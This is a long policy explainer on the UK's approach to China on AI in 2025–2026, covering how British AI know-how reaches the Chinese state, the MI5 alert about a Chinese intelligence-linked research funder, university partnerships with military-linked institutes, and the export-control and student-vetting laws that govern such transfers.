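# UK policy toward China on AI: technology transfer, joint research and cooperation on shared risks

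## What is the UK trying to achieve with China on AI?

The UK uses laws, official advice and diplomacy to manage research links, trade and talks on artificial intelligence (AI) with China, one of the world's two leading AI powers. Ministers want to stop sensitive know-how from reaching the Chinese military and intelligence services, keep the benefits of joint research and of Chinese students at British universities, and work with the Chinese government on AI dangers that no country can contain alone.

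These aims conflicted during 2026. On 20 May, officials from both countries met in Beijing and agreed to deepen cooperation on governing and developing AI, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). On 30 September, the government urgently told universities to review their ties with the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), as Times Higher Education reported in *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026). MI5, Britain's domestic security service, says CGTRI, which funds research, works for China's Ministry of State Security. China called the allegation fabricated, according to Free Press Journal's *UK Universities To Cut Ties With China Research Institute* (2026).

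A state can in principle negotiate with a government while trying to keep that government's spies out. This is harder when one activity serves several purposes. For example, a joint project to make AI systems more reliable may produce good science, income for a British laboratory and a method that a weapons designer in China can use.

### The three aims

Protecting know-how means controlling technology transfer, which is the movement of know-how, designs, software, data or skilled people from one country to another, whether lawful, unlawful or unnoticed. It covers both the theft of source code and a doctoral graduate's return home. Much AI research is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. For example, software that tracks pedestrians for a self-driving car can track people for a drone. Research security is the usual name for the laws, checks and habits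 that stop a hostile state from stealing, misusing or steering research.

Ministers wrote in the national security strategy of June 2025 that Chinese espionage, interference in British democracy and the undermining of economic security had all increased in recent years, as Hughes reported in *UK seeks ‘trade and investment relationship’ with China despite spying risk* (2025). They were describing Chinese activity as a whole. How much of it concerns AI, and how much any lost know-how has helped those who obtained it, are separate questions.

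The case for research ties rests partly on knowledge and partly on money. In *China and the UK economy* (2026), which faulted ministers for having no working framework on China, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the country as a world-leading science power whose innovations British firms want to use. Universities also depend on Chinese students and partnerships for funding that Hughes calls vital. The two interests can be pursued separately, since a university could drop a risky laboratory partnership and still teach fee-paying undergraduates from China.

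Cooperation on shared risks mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, made the case for such cooperation at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, saying that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." MI6 is tracking the risk that rogue actors will use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to attack national infrastructure and the cryptography that the world economy relies on, the Associated Press reported in *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

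Her point applies most strongly to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer publishes such a model, nobody can recall the copies. British law does not apply to a laboratory in Shanghai, so a British minister who wants dangerous abilities tested before release needs the developer or the Chinese government to agree. Metreweli therefore asked American and Chinese developers to let independent testers examine their models before release, and called for crisis hotlines with China (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She had no agreement to announce (Europeans TODAY, 2026, *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*).

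Chinese officials have already linked this aim to the first one. In autumn 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the cyber defence arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied on 4 November that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety, according to *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A complaint at a press briefing is easy to make, and Mao did not say that China would leave any talks. Still, British officials now know that China may bring up a public warning the next time they ask for cooperation.

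The three aims are roughly the government's general priorities for China, applied to AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists those priorities as national security, economic growth and cooperation on global issues, and complains that ministers have not turned them into clear policies and rules. Ministers have also not published a China strategy, so readers have to infer from individual decisions which aim takes priority when two conflict.

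### What is at stake for each side

Trade between the UK and China is about £140 billion a year, roughly 7% of the UK total, by the committee's figures. In the year to September 2025, the UK imported about two and a half times as much from China as it exported there. AI makes up a small and poorly measured part of this trade. Much of what matters in AI moves through published papers, downloaded models and people changing jobs, which trade statistics don't capture well.

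China builds AI on a larger scale than Britain does. Metreweli said in Doha that Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models, and she concluded that the Chinese government has an important say in how the world handles the resulting risks and opportunities. The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried her remarks in Chinese in *英军情六处处长：英国为遏制与人工智能相关的威胁希望与中国建立对话机制* (2026).

Britain's strengths in AI are university research, skilled people and testing. Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier laboratories, is based in London but owned by an American company. The state's own asset is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. According to Constantin, Metreweli put its funding at 0.004% of global AI spending. A policy that considered only the transfer of know-how to China would be incomplete, because Britain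 has expertise that China may want, and China has models and research that British firms and scientists want.

### From the "golden era" to the China audit

A decade ago British ministers talked about China mainly as a market. President Xi Jinping's visit in 2015 led to the announcement of a "golden era" in relations, with promises of closer cooperation and more commerce, according to *Assessing the UK–China Commercial Relationship* by the defence think tank RUSI.

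The decision over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, marked the end of that period. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government allowed the company a limited role in Britain's 5G mobile networks, capped at 35% and kept out of the most sensitive parts. Four months later the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC then advised that it could no longer be confident about the security of equipment built from substitute parts. In July ministers reversed the decision, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and telling operators to remove what they had installed by the end of 2027. The US restrictions had changed Britain's assessment of what Huawei would supply next, although the equipment already installed was the same.

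Security then became a larger part of the policy. Parliament passed the National Security and Investment Act in 2021, which lets ministers review and block acquisitions, and in 2023 Rishi Sunak's government described China as an "epoch-defining" challenge. Yet that same year Sunak invited Chinese officials to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The UK was therefore already trying to both guard against China and include it in talks on AI before the present Labour government took office.

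Labour took office in July 2024 promising a strategic, long-term and consistent approach to China, and began to re-engage. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing that October. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2024) had urged him to raise AI during the visit. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, exactly a year before the 2026 meeting.

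Labour had also promised an audit of the whole relationship, and Lammy reported on it to the Commons on 24 June 2025. He called China "a sophisticated and persistent threat", stronger language than the government had used before, and told MPs that "not engaging with China is therefore no choice at all." According to Hughes, he also announced £600 million for the intelligence services and measures to build expertise on China in the civil service.

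Ministers kept the audit classified, releasing only Lammy's statement and a summary in the national security strategy. The summary contained general findings and recommendations: more capacity to deal with China across the national security system, direct high-level contact with Beijing, and guidance for businesses and universities with important Chinese partners. Chatham House, in *Is China friend or foe to the UK?* (2025), objected that a serious audit would have gone through the economy sector by sector, from investment and ownership to supply chains. Without that detail, a head of department considering a Chinese partner in machine learning could learn from the summary that the government saw both threat and opportunity, but not which kinds of work it most wanted to protect.

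The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also criticised the government for setting out to re-engage without having finalised its audit or published a strategy. The dates support this for the start of re-engagement, since Lammy went to Beijing eight months before he reported the audit's findings.

Keir Starmer travelled to China early in 2026, the first British prime minister to do so in eight years. He and Xi agreed to build what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called a "long-term and consistent comprehensive strategic partnership" (*The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing*, 2026). Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July. A month earlier, Wang (2026) had written in *Will Andy Burnham shake up the UK’s China policy* that Burnham's past statements suggested he saw China mainly in terms of economic development.

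Burnham has so far kept to Starmer's line. He and Xi affirmed the partnership in a call on 8 September, according to *PM call with President Xi of China* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham also raised domestic security, the war in Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights. The published account does not mention AI. The warning about CGTRI followed three weeks after the call.

### Who decides

No single minister is responsible for policy toward China on AI. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister, settles the largest questions and is the natural place to resolve disputes between security and growth. Below the council, the work is spread across departments that Burnham rearranged within days of taking office.

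He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had held both science and AI. Most of its science work went to the trade department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), and its digital work to the culture department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office set out the transfers in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). These are the ones that bear on China and AI:

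| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | DBIST |
| Trade | Department for Business and Trade | DBIST |
| Security screening of takeovers | Cabinet Office | DBIST |
| Telecoms | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

Jonathan Reynolds received the business and science brief and Lucy Powell became education secretary, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). Ed Miliband became foreign secretary, John Healey chancellor and Wes Streeting defence secretary, as Global Times reported in *China’s policy and position on developing China-UK relations are consistent* (2026).

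The new arrangement puts some of the conflict within one department. Reynolds's department promotes trade with China, supports research and houses the Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers for national security risks. This combination is not entirely new, since the unit was part of the business department until 2023. A single secretary of state may be better placed to weigh a deal's benefits against its risks, but he is also responsible for growth, which gives him a reason to approve it.

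AISI has instead moved to the centre of government, where a new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI will drive overall strategy. The Foreign Office still leads talks with Beijing. One of its directors, Chris Jones, co-chaired the 2025 dialogue with the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, and officials from DSIT and the Cabinet Office also took part, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With DSIT gone, the Foreign Office must now get technical expertise from AISI in one department and research policy expertise from another.

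The security agencies supply warnings. MI5 investigates espionage, and its National Protective Security Authority advises universities and companies on how to guard their work. In October 2026 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, opened a centre to assess threats from AI, as Constantin mentions. Neither MI5 nor the Authority can forbid a collaboration. They can tell a vice-chancellor as much as they are willing to disclose and leave the decision to the university.

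People outside government therefore make many of the everyday choices. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, sets conditions on its grants. Universities are independent and choose their own staff, students and partners within the law. A university that accepts money directly from a Chinese funder does not need UKRI's consent, and it needs a minister's consent only if the work falls under a specific legal control.

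## How does British AI know-how reach the Chinese state, and how much does it matter?

British AI know-how reaches China through Chinese-funded research, co-authored papers, people who change jobs, licences, investments, hacking and openly available publications. Much of this is lawful and ordinary. Some of it has involved Chinese weapons makers and, according to MI5, the Ministry of State Security. There is far less public evidence about what new capabilities, if any, those recipients gained.

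Different kinds of know-how move by different routes. Ideas can be published in a paper, and a thief can copy code or a trained model in minutes. Tacit skill is practical knowledge that people gain by doing the work, such as why a training run keeps failing or which results to distrust. It moves mostly with the people who have it. A company can license a hardware design, but it will often need the design's engineers to explain it.

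| Route | What mainly moves | What the university can see |
|---|---|---|
| Funded research | Ideas, results, code, sometimes data | The partner and the contract, but often not who funds the partner |
| Joint papers | Ideas, methods, code, some tacit skill | The finished paper, but often not the exchanges before it |
| People who move | Tacit skill, contacts, unpublished ideas | The departure, but seldom the work that follows |
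| Licences and investment | Patents, software, hardware designs | The first deal, but less once a company changes hands |
| Cyber theft | Data, code, trained models, drafts | Often nothing until someone finds the breach |
| Open publication | Ideas, and often code and trained models | The publication, but not who uses it |

In a joint address with the FBI in 2022, MI5 described how the Chinese Communist Party gathers privileged information through many channels at once, a method sometimes called "thousand grains of sand". An academic who hands over one piece may think it harmless, and no single university sees all the pieces.

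### Funded research and the CGTRI alert

MI5 published its Espionage Alert about CGTRI on 30 September 2026. It was the first such alert the agency had published independently, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and existed mainly to fund research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". More than 100 UK-linked academics had contributed to projects the institute funded. Times Higher Education described CGTRI as part of a state-owned conglomerate.

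The projects covered AI, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object. Covert communications and steganography have clear uses in spying. For example, an informant might hide a report in a holiday photograph, and machine learning can help both to hide such data and to detect it. "AI" is a much broader label. It could cover software for sorting intercepted messages or work with no obvious link to spying, and MI5's public description does not specify which.

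MI5 said that CGTRI's links to the MSS were obfuscated and that many academics and institutions would have dealt with the institute in good faith. The institute also has a second English name, China Academy of General Technology, so a search for one name could miss the other. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* that some academics may not have known CGTRI was funding their work. A British scientist could agree a project with a Chinese university without learning where the university got its grant. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) reports that the official advice therefore included checking that CGTRI was not the ultimate source of money for work with Chinese universities.

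Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, reported finding three papers that CGTRI had funded. Reporters traced them within nine days of the alert, so the funder's name was probably already public. But a reader who saw the name would not have known that CGTRI was linked to the MSS.

Accounts differ on what the academics received. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that CGTRI had given money to 100 or more academics and got access to their research in return, and that some had also received honours. Reuters quoted a weaker claim from the alert, that academics contributed to projects with CGTRI funding. A British co-author can do that without receiving any of the money, if the whole grant stays in China. The Guardian also reported that MI5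 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information passing back to Chinese intelligence, but MI5 has not published that evidence.

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, went further than MI5's advice to review ties. He asked university chiefs in a letter to help their staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). Anyone who continues these arrangements now risks prosecution under the National Security Act 2023. Chris McDonald, the science minister, said the government was making sure universities had the advice and support they needed.

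Doing what Jarvis asked may be difficult. Wonkhe pointed out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that tracing an overseas partner's money to its source is very hard. Wonkhe's deputy editor, David Kernohan, concluded that the usual private warnings had not worked well enough. Less than eight months earlier, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, had given such a warning to leaders of more than 70 universities, briefing them on espionage by China and Russia (Donaldson, 2026, *MI5 issues major warning to British universities over threat from China*).

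China's embassy in London denied the allegations, protested formally and urged British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation. Outsiders cannot fully check either account. MI5's deserves more weight than a bare assertion because the agency named a specific organisation and opened the way to prosecutions in which a court could test its claims. But those claims are mainly about who paid for the research and why, and nobody has said publicly how well the research worked.

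### The Jiangsu institute's deal with Imperial

Chinese weapons makers have also approached British universities under their own names. In 2019 the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute (JARI), a state-owned enterprise, signed a three-year, £3 million partnership with the Data Science Institute at Imperial College London, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Attempted Covert Military Drone Tie-Up With UK University*. Read's *UK University Collaboration with China Sparks National Security Concerns* notes that JARI is known for helping to develop China's drone warships. The partners planned a "Future Digital Ocean Innovation Centre" to work on ocean forecasting, deep learning for ocean data, port logistics and blockchain for trade documents. JARI would sponsor doctoral students as well.

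These subjects all have obvious civilian uses. But in 2018 JARI had sent an Imperial employee an email in Mandarin that proposed military uses for the research. According to Read, these included "smart military bases". UK-China Transparency, a non-profit group that investigates ties between the two countries, obtained the email through a freedom of information request. The email chains that Imperial released contain no English translation of the military part. Imperial therefore had direct evidence of a military purpose before it signed the deal, although the managers who approved the deal may never have read that part of the email.

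Imperial ended the partnership in March 2021, after considering export control law and consulting the government, and returned the money. *Imperial prof developed military drone tech with China, documentary claims*, in the college's student newspaper Felix, reports that Imperial said no research had taken place under the agreement. If so, JARI gained little from the agreement itself, and the case is evidence of an attempted transfer.

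Charles Parton, a China specialist at RUSI, thought Imperial should never have signed. In RUSI's *Chinese firm sought to use UK university links to access AI*, he asked how much effort it took to work out that JARI produced weapons. No secret intelligence was needed to find that out, but CGTRI is a harder problem because its name reveals nothing and its link to the MSS was not public.

JARI was one of several such partners. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Imperial received more than £18 million from Chinese military-linked institutes and companies between 2017 and 2022. Cambridge accepted over £2 million from a leading Chinese maker of military drones, according to Varsity's *Foreign states could be stealing Cambridge research, warns MI5*. The university also announced that it would end a partnership with a state-owned company that called itself China's only manufacturer of intercontinental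 nuclear missiles, according to RAND's *Educating Academics Will Ease UK Universities' Foreign Influence Crisis* (2023).

Universities seem to have stopped making the largest of these deals. Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* inquiry on 9 June 2026 that multimillion-pound programmes with the Chinese military no longer happen. The remaining routes are funders who hide their identity and work that involves no contract.

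### Joint papers

Two scientists who met at a conference can exchange ideas, drafts and code for a year, and their universities may not hear of it until the paper appears. Dunning told the committee that he had a list of recent papers with military or dual uses, including some on coordinating swarms of drones. In each case one author worked at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. He said such papers were very easy to find.

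In a coordinated swarm, many vehicles divide up a task, avoid collisions and carry on when one fails or loses its radio link. Warehouse robots and survey boats use much the same mathematics, so a paper on the subject is not necessarily military. The co-author's employer is better evidence of who might use the result. Dunning did not tell MPs how many papers were on his list, or what any of them had contributed to Chinese weapons.

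Between 2017 and 2020 Yike Guo, the founding director of Imperial's Data Science Institute, wrote eight papers with Shanghai University researchers about steering unmanned aircraft and boats and using them in combat, Felix reported. In one they proposed an attack strategy modelled on wolves, and in another they described an algorithm to help unmanned boats intercept intruders. The Shanghai group's institute also works with the Chinese military, according to UK-China Transparency. In 2022 Guo published a paper with co-authors from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre on using AI to improve missile aerodynamics.

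Guo replied that this was basic, open and peer-reviewed research, and that he had mentioned particular applications only as illustrations. His reply is a partial answer. Anyone can read the papers, so their published contents gave the Chinese military no exclusive knowledge. But a co-author usually learns more than a reader, because he sees which attempts failed, can run the code, and can ask why one setting worked better than another. If these collaborations helped the Chinese military, much of the help may have come from such exchanges, which leave little public trace.

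Universities find informal collaboration the hardest to monitor. Dunning distinguished institutional partnerships, which involve funding and advice from officials, from academics working informally with colleagues in China. Ben Moore, who spoke for universities at the same committee hearing, agreed that collaboration without university oversight was a "massive risk". He said universities were now sending trainers to departmental meetings every month to remind staff how to identify risky partners. Christopher Smith of UKRI added that institutions struggle most to know who is talking to whom when ideas are at an early stage. Partners may have been sharing their thinking for months before anyone writes a grant application.

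### People, licences and investment

Researchers who change jobs take with them skills that their papers don't record. When Guo visited a JARI research centre in 2019, one of his former doctoral students at Imperial was a vice-chief engineer there, according to Felix. Guo became provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in December 2022. Scientists often change jobs and countries, and a university cannot list everything a departing colleague knows or get it back.

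Money is often enough reason for a researcher to move to China. Dunning told the committee that a Chinese researcher in Britain who wanted to start a company would find electricity at a tenth of the price in China, and much simpler planning rules. A founder who moves for these reasons takes skills to China even if its intelligence services never approached them.

Chinese intelligence also recruits people directly. In October 2023 McCallum said suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 Britons, some through LinkedIn, as City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* reported. He told vice-chancellors at the February 2026 briefing that agents also used financial inducements to recruit academic staff and students, according to Newswav's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat*. The 20,000 figure covers approaches in every field,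 whether or not they succeeded. It indicates how hard China is trying, but cannot be used to estimate how much AI research has been lost.

A licence gives a company the legal right to use a patent, software or a chip design. An investor in a university start-up can ask for technical information, take a seat on the board, and later press for production to move. City AM reported that MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese firms consider or try to gain access to sensitive British technology through investment. Once know-how is in China, the university that shared it may have trouble enforcing the terms. Dunning asked MPs whether Oxford could really go to China and sue over a breach of its intellectual property.

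One founder can combine several of these routes. UnHerd (2024) reported that an Imperial computing professor and his former doctoral student had co-founded a manufacturing company in Shenzhen, where the professor was chief scientific officer for years. Part of the funding for his university research came from a Chinese state laboratory for satellite communications that works closely with the military. The report does not establish that a British design ended up in a Chinese weapon.

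### Cyber theft and open publication

Hackers can take what researchers have not published, such as sensitive data, drafts and trained models. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examined this threat with Cardiff University academics in an April 2025 report, *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*. The report concluded that British AI research is a particularly high-priority target for states seeking a technological advantage (Cardiff University, 2025). It named China along with Russia, North Korea and Iran (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*), and found that states had used "espionage, theft, and duplicitous collaboration" (quoted in TechRadar, *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research*).

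The researchers gave several reasons why a state would want this work. AI projects often use sensitive datasets, and whoever obtains the data behind a defence model may learn what military planners worry about. A thief can also reverse-engineer a model or adapt it for another purpose. Protective tools are attractive too. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* explained that someone who steals a program that detects misuse of AI can practise against it until the misuse goes unnoticed.

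The researchers found that awareness of these risks was patchy across universities, and that academics under pressure to publish had little incentive to follow the government's guidance. They made thirteen recommendations. Universities would have to train new staff and postgraduate researchers in research security as a condition of grants, and would assess the risks of AI research before publishing it. A body such as UKRI would oversee a central record of risks and past decisions, so that one university could learn what another had found out about a partner. The researchers also proposed a classified map of AI research in British universities, which might have helped MI5 to see a hidden funder's projects together.

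The extent of the theft is unclear. Microsoft reported in October 2024 that almost half of British higher education institutions were suffering breaches or cyberattacks every week, according to ITPro. That figure includes attacks by ordinary criminals, and it doesn't measure how many attackers were Chinese or how many took AI research. A state also gains less from stealing work that researchers plan to publish anyway. A stolen draft may give it a few months' lead, whereas it might have had no other way to get a confidential dataset.

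Open publication probably moves more AI know-how than any other route, because researchers normally post their papers online, often with code and sometimes with a trained model, for anyone to use. According to *How the UK should protect its science and tech research*, a September 2026 paper from the think tank Chatham House, British universities thrive on openness, but it also exposes their knowledge to theft, unauthorised transfer and misuse. British scientists also read what their Chinese colleagues publish. A university that stopped publishing would withhold its work from Chinese engineers, but also from British companies and from other scientists who might find its mistakes.

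### What does a transfer add?

How much a transfer matters depends on its marginal contribution, which is what it adds to the capabilities the recipient already has or could soon get elsewhere. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would need 18 months to build a good controller for drone swarms on its own, but 12 months with a British co-author. The co-author's marginal contribution is six months. If an American group were going to publish an equally good method after 13 months, the contribution would be about one month.

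China already has a great deal of AI expertise. It spent over 3.3 trillion yuan on research and development in 2023, second only to the United States after adjusting for prices, according to Nature Research Intelligence's *The innovation and collaboration landscape in China* (2025). Its leading open-weight models are some months behind the best American models. Smith told the committee that America and China spend far more than everyone else on AI and similar fields, and that Britain does best in particular niches and applications. British university groups do not train frontier models, so they can add little to what Chinese companies already know about general abilities such as writing, coding or recognising images, and the British groups publish most of what they could add.

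China's main weakness in AI is computing power, of which it has far less than the United States. British academics could help China do more with limited computing power, for example through training methods that need fewer calculations, techniques for shrinking a finished model, or designs for more efficient processors. Such research is more useful to a country short of computing power than to one with plenty.

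In an April 2026 report, the Turing Institute's security researchers argued that future breakthroughs in frontier AI are unlikely to come from scale alone, and will come from combining techniques, hybrid systems and specialised models (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). If they are right, a good idea from a small British laboratory could matter more than the laboratory's budget suggests. However, researchers usually publish efficient methods too, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to invent their own. The case for protection is therefore stronger for unpublished methods and chip designs than for efficiency research in general.

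One good adviser could save a group working on a narrow military or surveillance application more time than he could save a large AI company. Far fewer people work on guiding a fleet of armed boats, shaping a missile or hiding messages from a foreign security service than on training language models, and they publish less of what they learn. The Chinese partner may also have a vessel, a sensor or an intelligence operation ready to use the result. In a field like steganography, a British expert's methods might also show the MSS how British investigators would look for a hidden message.

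Even in a narrow field, though, the recipient may already be well ahead. Felix reported that JARI began sea trials of a military drone ship in 2019, the year it signed an agreement with Imperial. A ship ready for trials has taken years to design, so JARI did not need Imperial to enter the field, and Imperial says no research took place under the agreement. JARI may have hoped the agreement would help it improve the ship's software later.

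In March 2024 the Financial Times identified research that Imperial academics had done with Chinese military-linked institutions. RUSI's *Imperial College London academics worked with Chinese military-linked institutions* (2024) reports Trevor Taylor of RUSI as saying that the research was not on the topics Western states had publicly called key to future military advances, such as AI, directed energy weapons and hypersonics. His comment is a reason not to assume that every paper with a military co-author matters, but it covers only one set of papers, and Guo's missile paper did involve AI.

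CGTRI's payments are good evidence that the MSS was interested in British expertise, but weak evidence of how much it gained. An intelligence service that pays for foreign research presumably expects something in return. Many funded projects come to nothing, though, and the MSS may have wanted the people as much as the results. The honours the Guardian reported would make sense as a way of cultivating academics who might be useful later.

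China may also pass what it learns to other states. Dunning reminded MPs of a Reuters report that Russia was sending military personnel to China for drone training. DIGIT's *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?* reports that a separate Turing Institute study examined cooperation on AI among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and called for more attention to the risks. An improvement that meant little to China's large forces could mean more to Russia, which is fighting a war in which drones are central. No public case shows a British method reaching Russia through China.

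### What the public evidence cannot show

Showing that a transfer did harm would take evidence that the Chinese partner used the British contribution, that the contribution worked, and that the partner could not soon have got the same thing elsewhere. A joint paper shows only that two people worked together on a subject, and perhaps that one of them had an employer that should have concerned the other.

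The government may know more than it has released. Moore told the committee that universities had been asking the government for some time to declassify real examples, even anonymous ones, but still had none. He said they were training staff with hypothetical American cases, while senior academics who had brought in millions of pounds were asking for proof that things really did go wrong. The CGTRI alert, issued less than four months later, named a real funder but did not describe a project or its consequences.

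A RUSI commentary, also published on Wired-Gov as *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, attributes the shortage of public reports on incidents and near misses to the sensitivities of both government and universities. According to RUSI, three Chinese officials threatened Sheffield Hallam University employees in April 2024 to make the university halt a research project. The BBC and the Guardian reported the case only in November 2025. The case involved intimidation rather than a transfer of know-how, but it shows how long a serious incident can stay out of public view.

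The known cases are also a poor sample. Journalists and campaigners look for alarming partnerships, so harmless ones rarely make the news, and nobody has published a count of all British AI collaborations with China to compare the bad ones with. But a successful theft or a well-hidden funder will not appear in the sample at all. The known cases could therefore make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

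## Which laws and checks stop a transfer, and what do they miss?

British ministers can stop a university from licensing a design to a Chinese company, emailing controlled software to Beijing or taking a Chinese doctoral student into a sensitive laboratory. In each case somebody has to apply for a licence, sign a contract or get a visa, which gives officials something to examine. Ministers have much less control over scientists who exchange ideas and drafts, because the law rarely requires them to tell anyone.

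Most of the system is recent. The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive universities, told MPs in written evidence that the government had introduced or strengthened four pieces of research security legislation since 2019. It had also set up an advice service for universities. The main instruments work like this:

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it takes | Maximum penalty |
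|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sending listed or military-relevant goods, software or know-how abroad | Trade department | Target of 20 working days for most standard applications | 10 years in prison |
| NSI Act | Gaining control of a company or asset | Business secretary, who took over from the Cabinet Office in July 2026 | 30 working days, then 75 or more for a full assessment | 5 years in prison, and a fine of £10 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is higher |
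| ATAS | Some foreign nationals joining sensitive research | Foreign Office | Normally weeks, but over six months in one case | None, but no visa without a certificate |
| National Security Act, section 3 | Materially helping a foreign intelligence service | Prosecutors and courts | No approval to seek | 14 years in prison |
| Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | Acting in Britain at a foreign state's direction | Nobody, since it only requires disclosure | Register within 28 days, or 10 for the highest-risk states | 2 years in prison, or 5 for the highest-risk states |
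| RCAT and Trusted Research | A university seeking advice | The university | No fixed time | None |

### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send listed or military-relevant goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the trade department, handles applications and consults other departments about who will use the item and for what. It aims to decide 70% of standard applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60.

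A researcher can transfer technology to China without shipping anything physical, by emailing a design, explaining it on a video call or letting a colleague there open a file on a British server. Lawyers call these intangible transfers. Flying to Shanghai with controlled code on a laptop is also an export, even if nobody else looks at it. Topley therefore advises University of Bath researchers, in *Why Trusted Research Matters Now*, to borrow a blank device when they travel. Bath also checks ethics applications for export control problems, which may identify projects whose leaders had not thought about the law.

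The control lists describe items by function and performance, and "AI" is not a category on them. A navigation program may therefore need a licence because of the vehicle it steers, but the learning method inside it does not. Since May 2022 the government has also been able to require a licence for unlisted technology by telling the exporter that Chinese military, police or security forces may use it, but officials can only do this if they know about the project.

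Universities rely heavily on two exemptions. Researchers need no licence to share listed technology that is already in the public domain, or to share basic scientific research. The law defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A proof about how a hundred machines can agree on a common heading fits that definition well, but software that steers a particular patrol boat does not, even if its author works in a mathematics department. Much of robotics lies between the two, and the researcher usually makes the first judgement about whether a project counts as basic research.

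Yike Guo, the Imperial computer scientist who wrote papers with researchers linked to the Chinese military, defended the papers as basic and open research. The exemptions rest on much the same ideas, but publication exempts only what is in the paper. Drafts, unpublished code and advice given during the work are not public, so someone who shares them with a co-author in China must be sure that the work counts as basic research or that the lists don't cover it.

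Export law also mostly covers only transfers out of the UK. Unless special rules on weapons of mass destruction apply, a supervisor can teach a Chinese student in a Leeds laboratory without an export licence, even if emailing the same material to Beijing would require one. The government controls that kind of transfer by vetting the student.

### Vetting students and researchers

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) vets some foreign students and researchers before they may work in sensitive subjects. Chinese applicants need an ATAS certificate to get a visa, while citizens of the United States, Japan, the EU and several other allies are exempt. Ben Moore, who handles international policy for the Russell Group, told MPs that the Foreign Office draws on sources across government for security vetting and that the scheme covers even veterinary science (Business and Trade Committee,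 *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Refusals rose steeply after 2020. The Guardian reported in March 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Those figures cover all nationalities. Part of the rise came about because ministers extended the scheme in 2021 to cover researchers as well as students, which gave officials more people to vet.

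Universities complain more about delays than about refusals. Moore told the committee that one research project, sponsored by large British companies, depended on two Chinese doctoral students. The government took more than six months to say whether the university could recruit them, and the industrial partner withdrew. Moore said universities did not mind the government saying "no", as long as the answer was quick and based on evidence.

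He did not name the university or the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether the delay was the sponsor's only reason for leaving. His remark that the two students were apparently the only people in the world who could do the work also sounds like something a sponsor might say to hurry officials along. Still, the Russell Group said in written evidence that ATAS delays have led more than one large company to pull out of joint research. A decision that comes too late has the same effect on the project as a refusal, even though nobody has found that the student is a risk.

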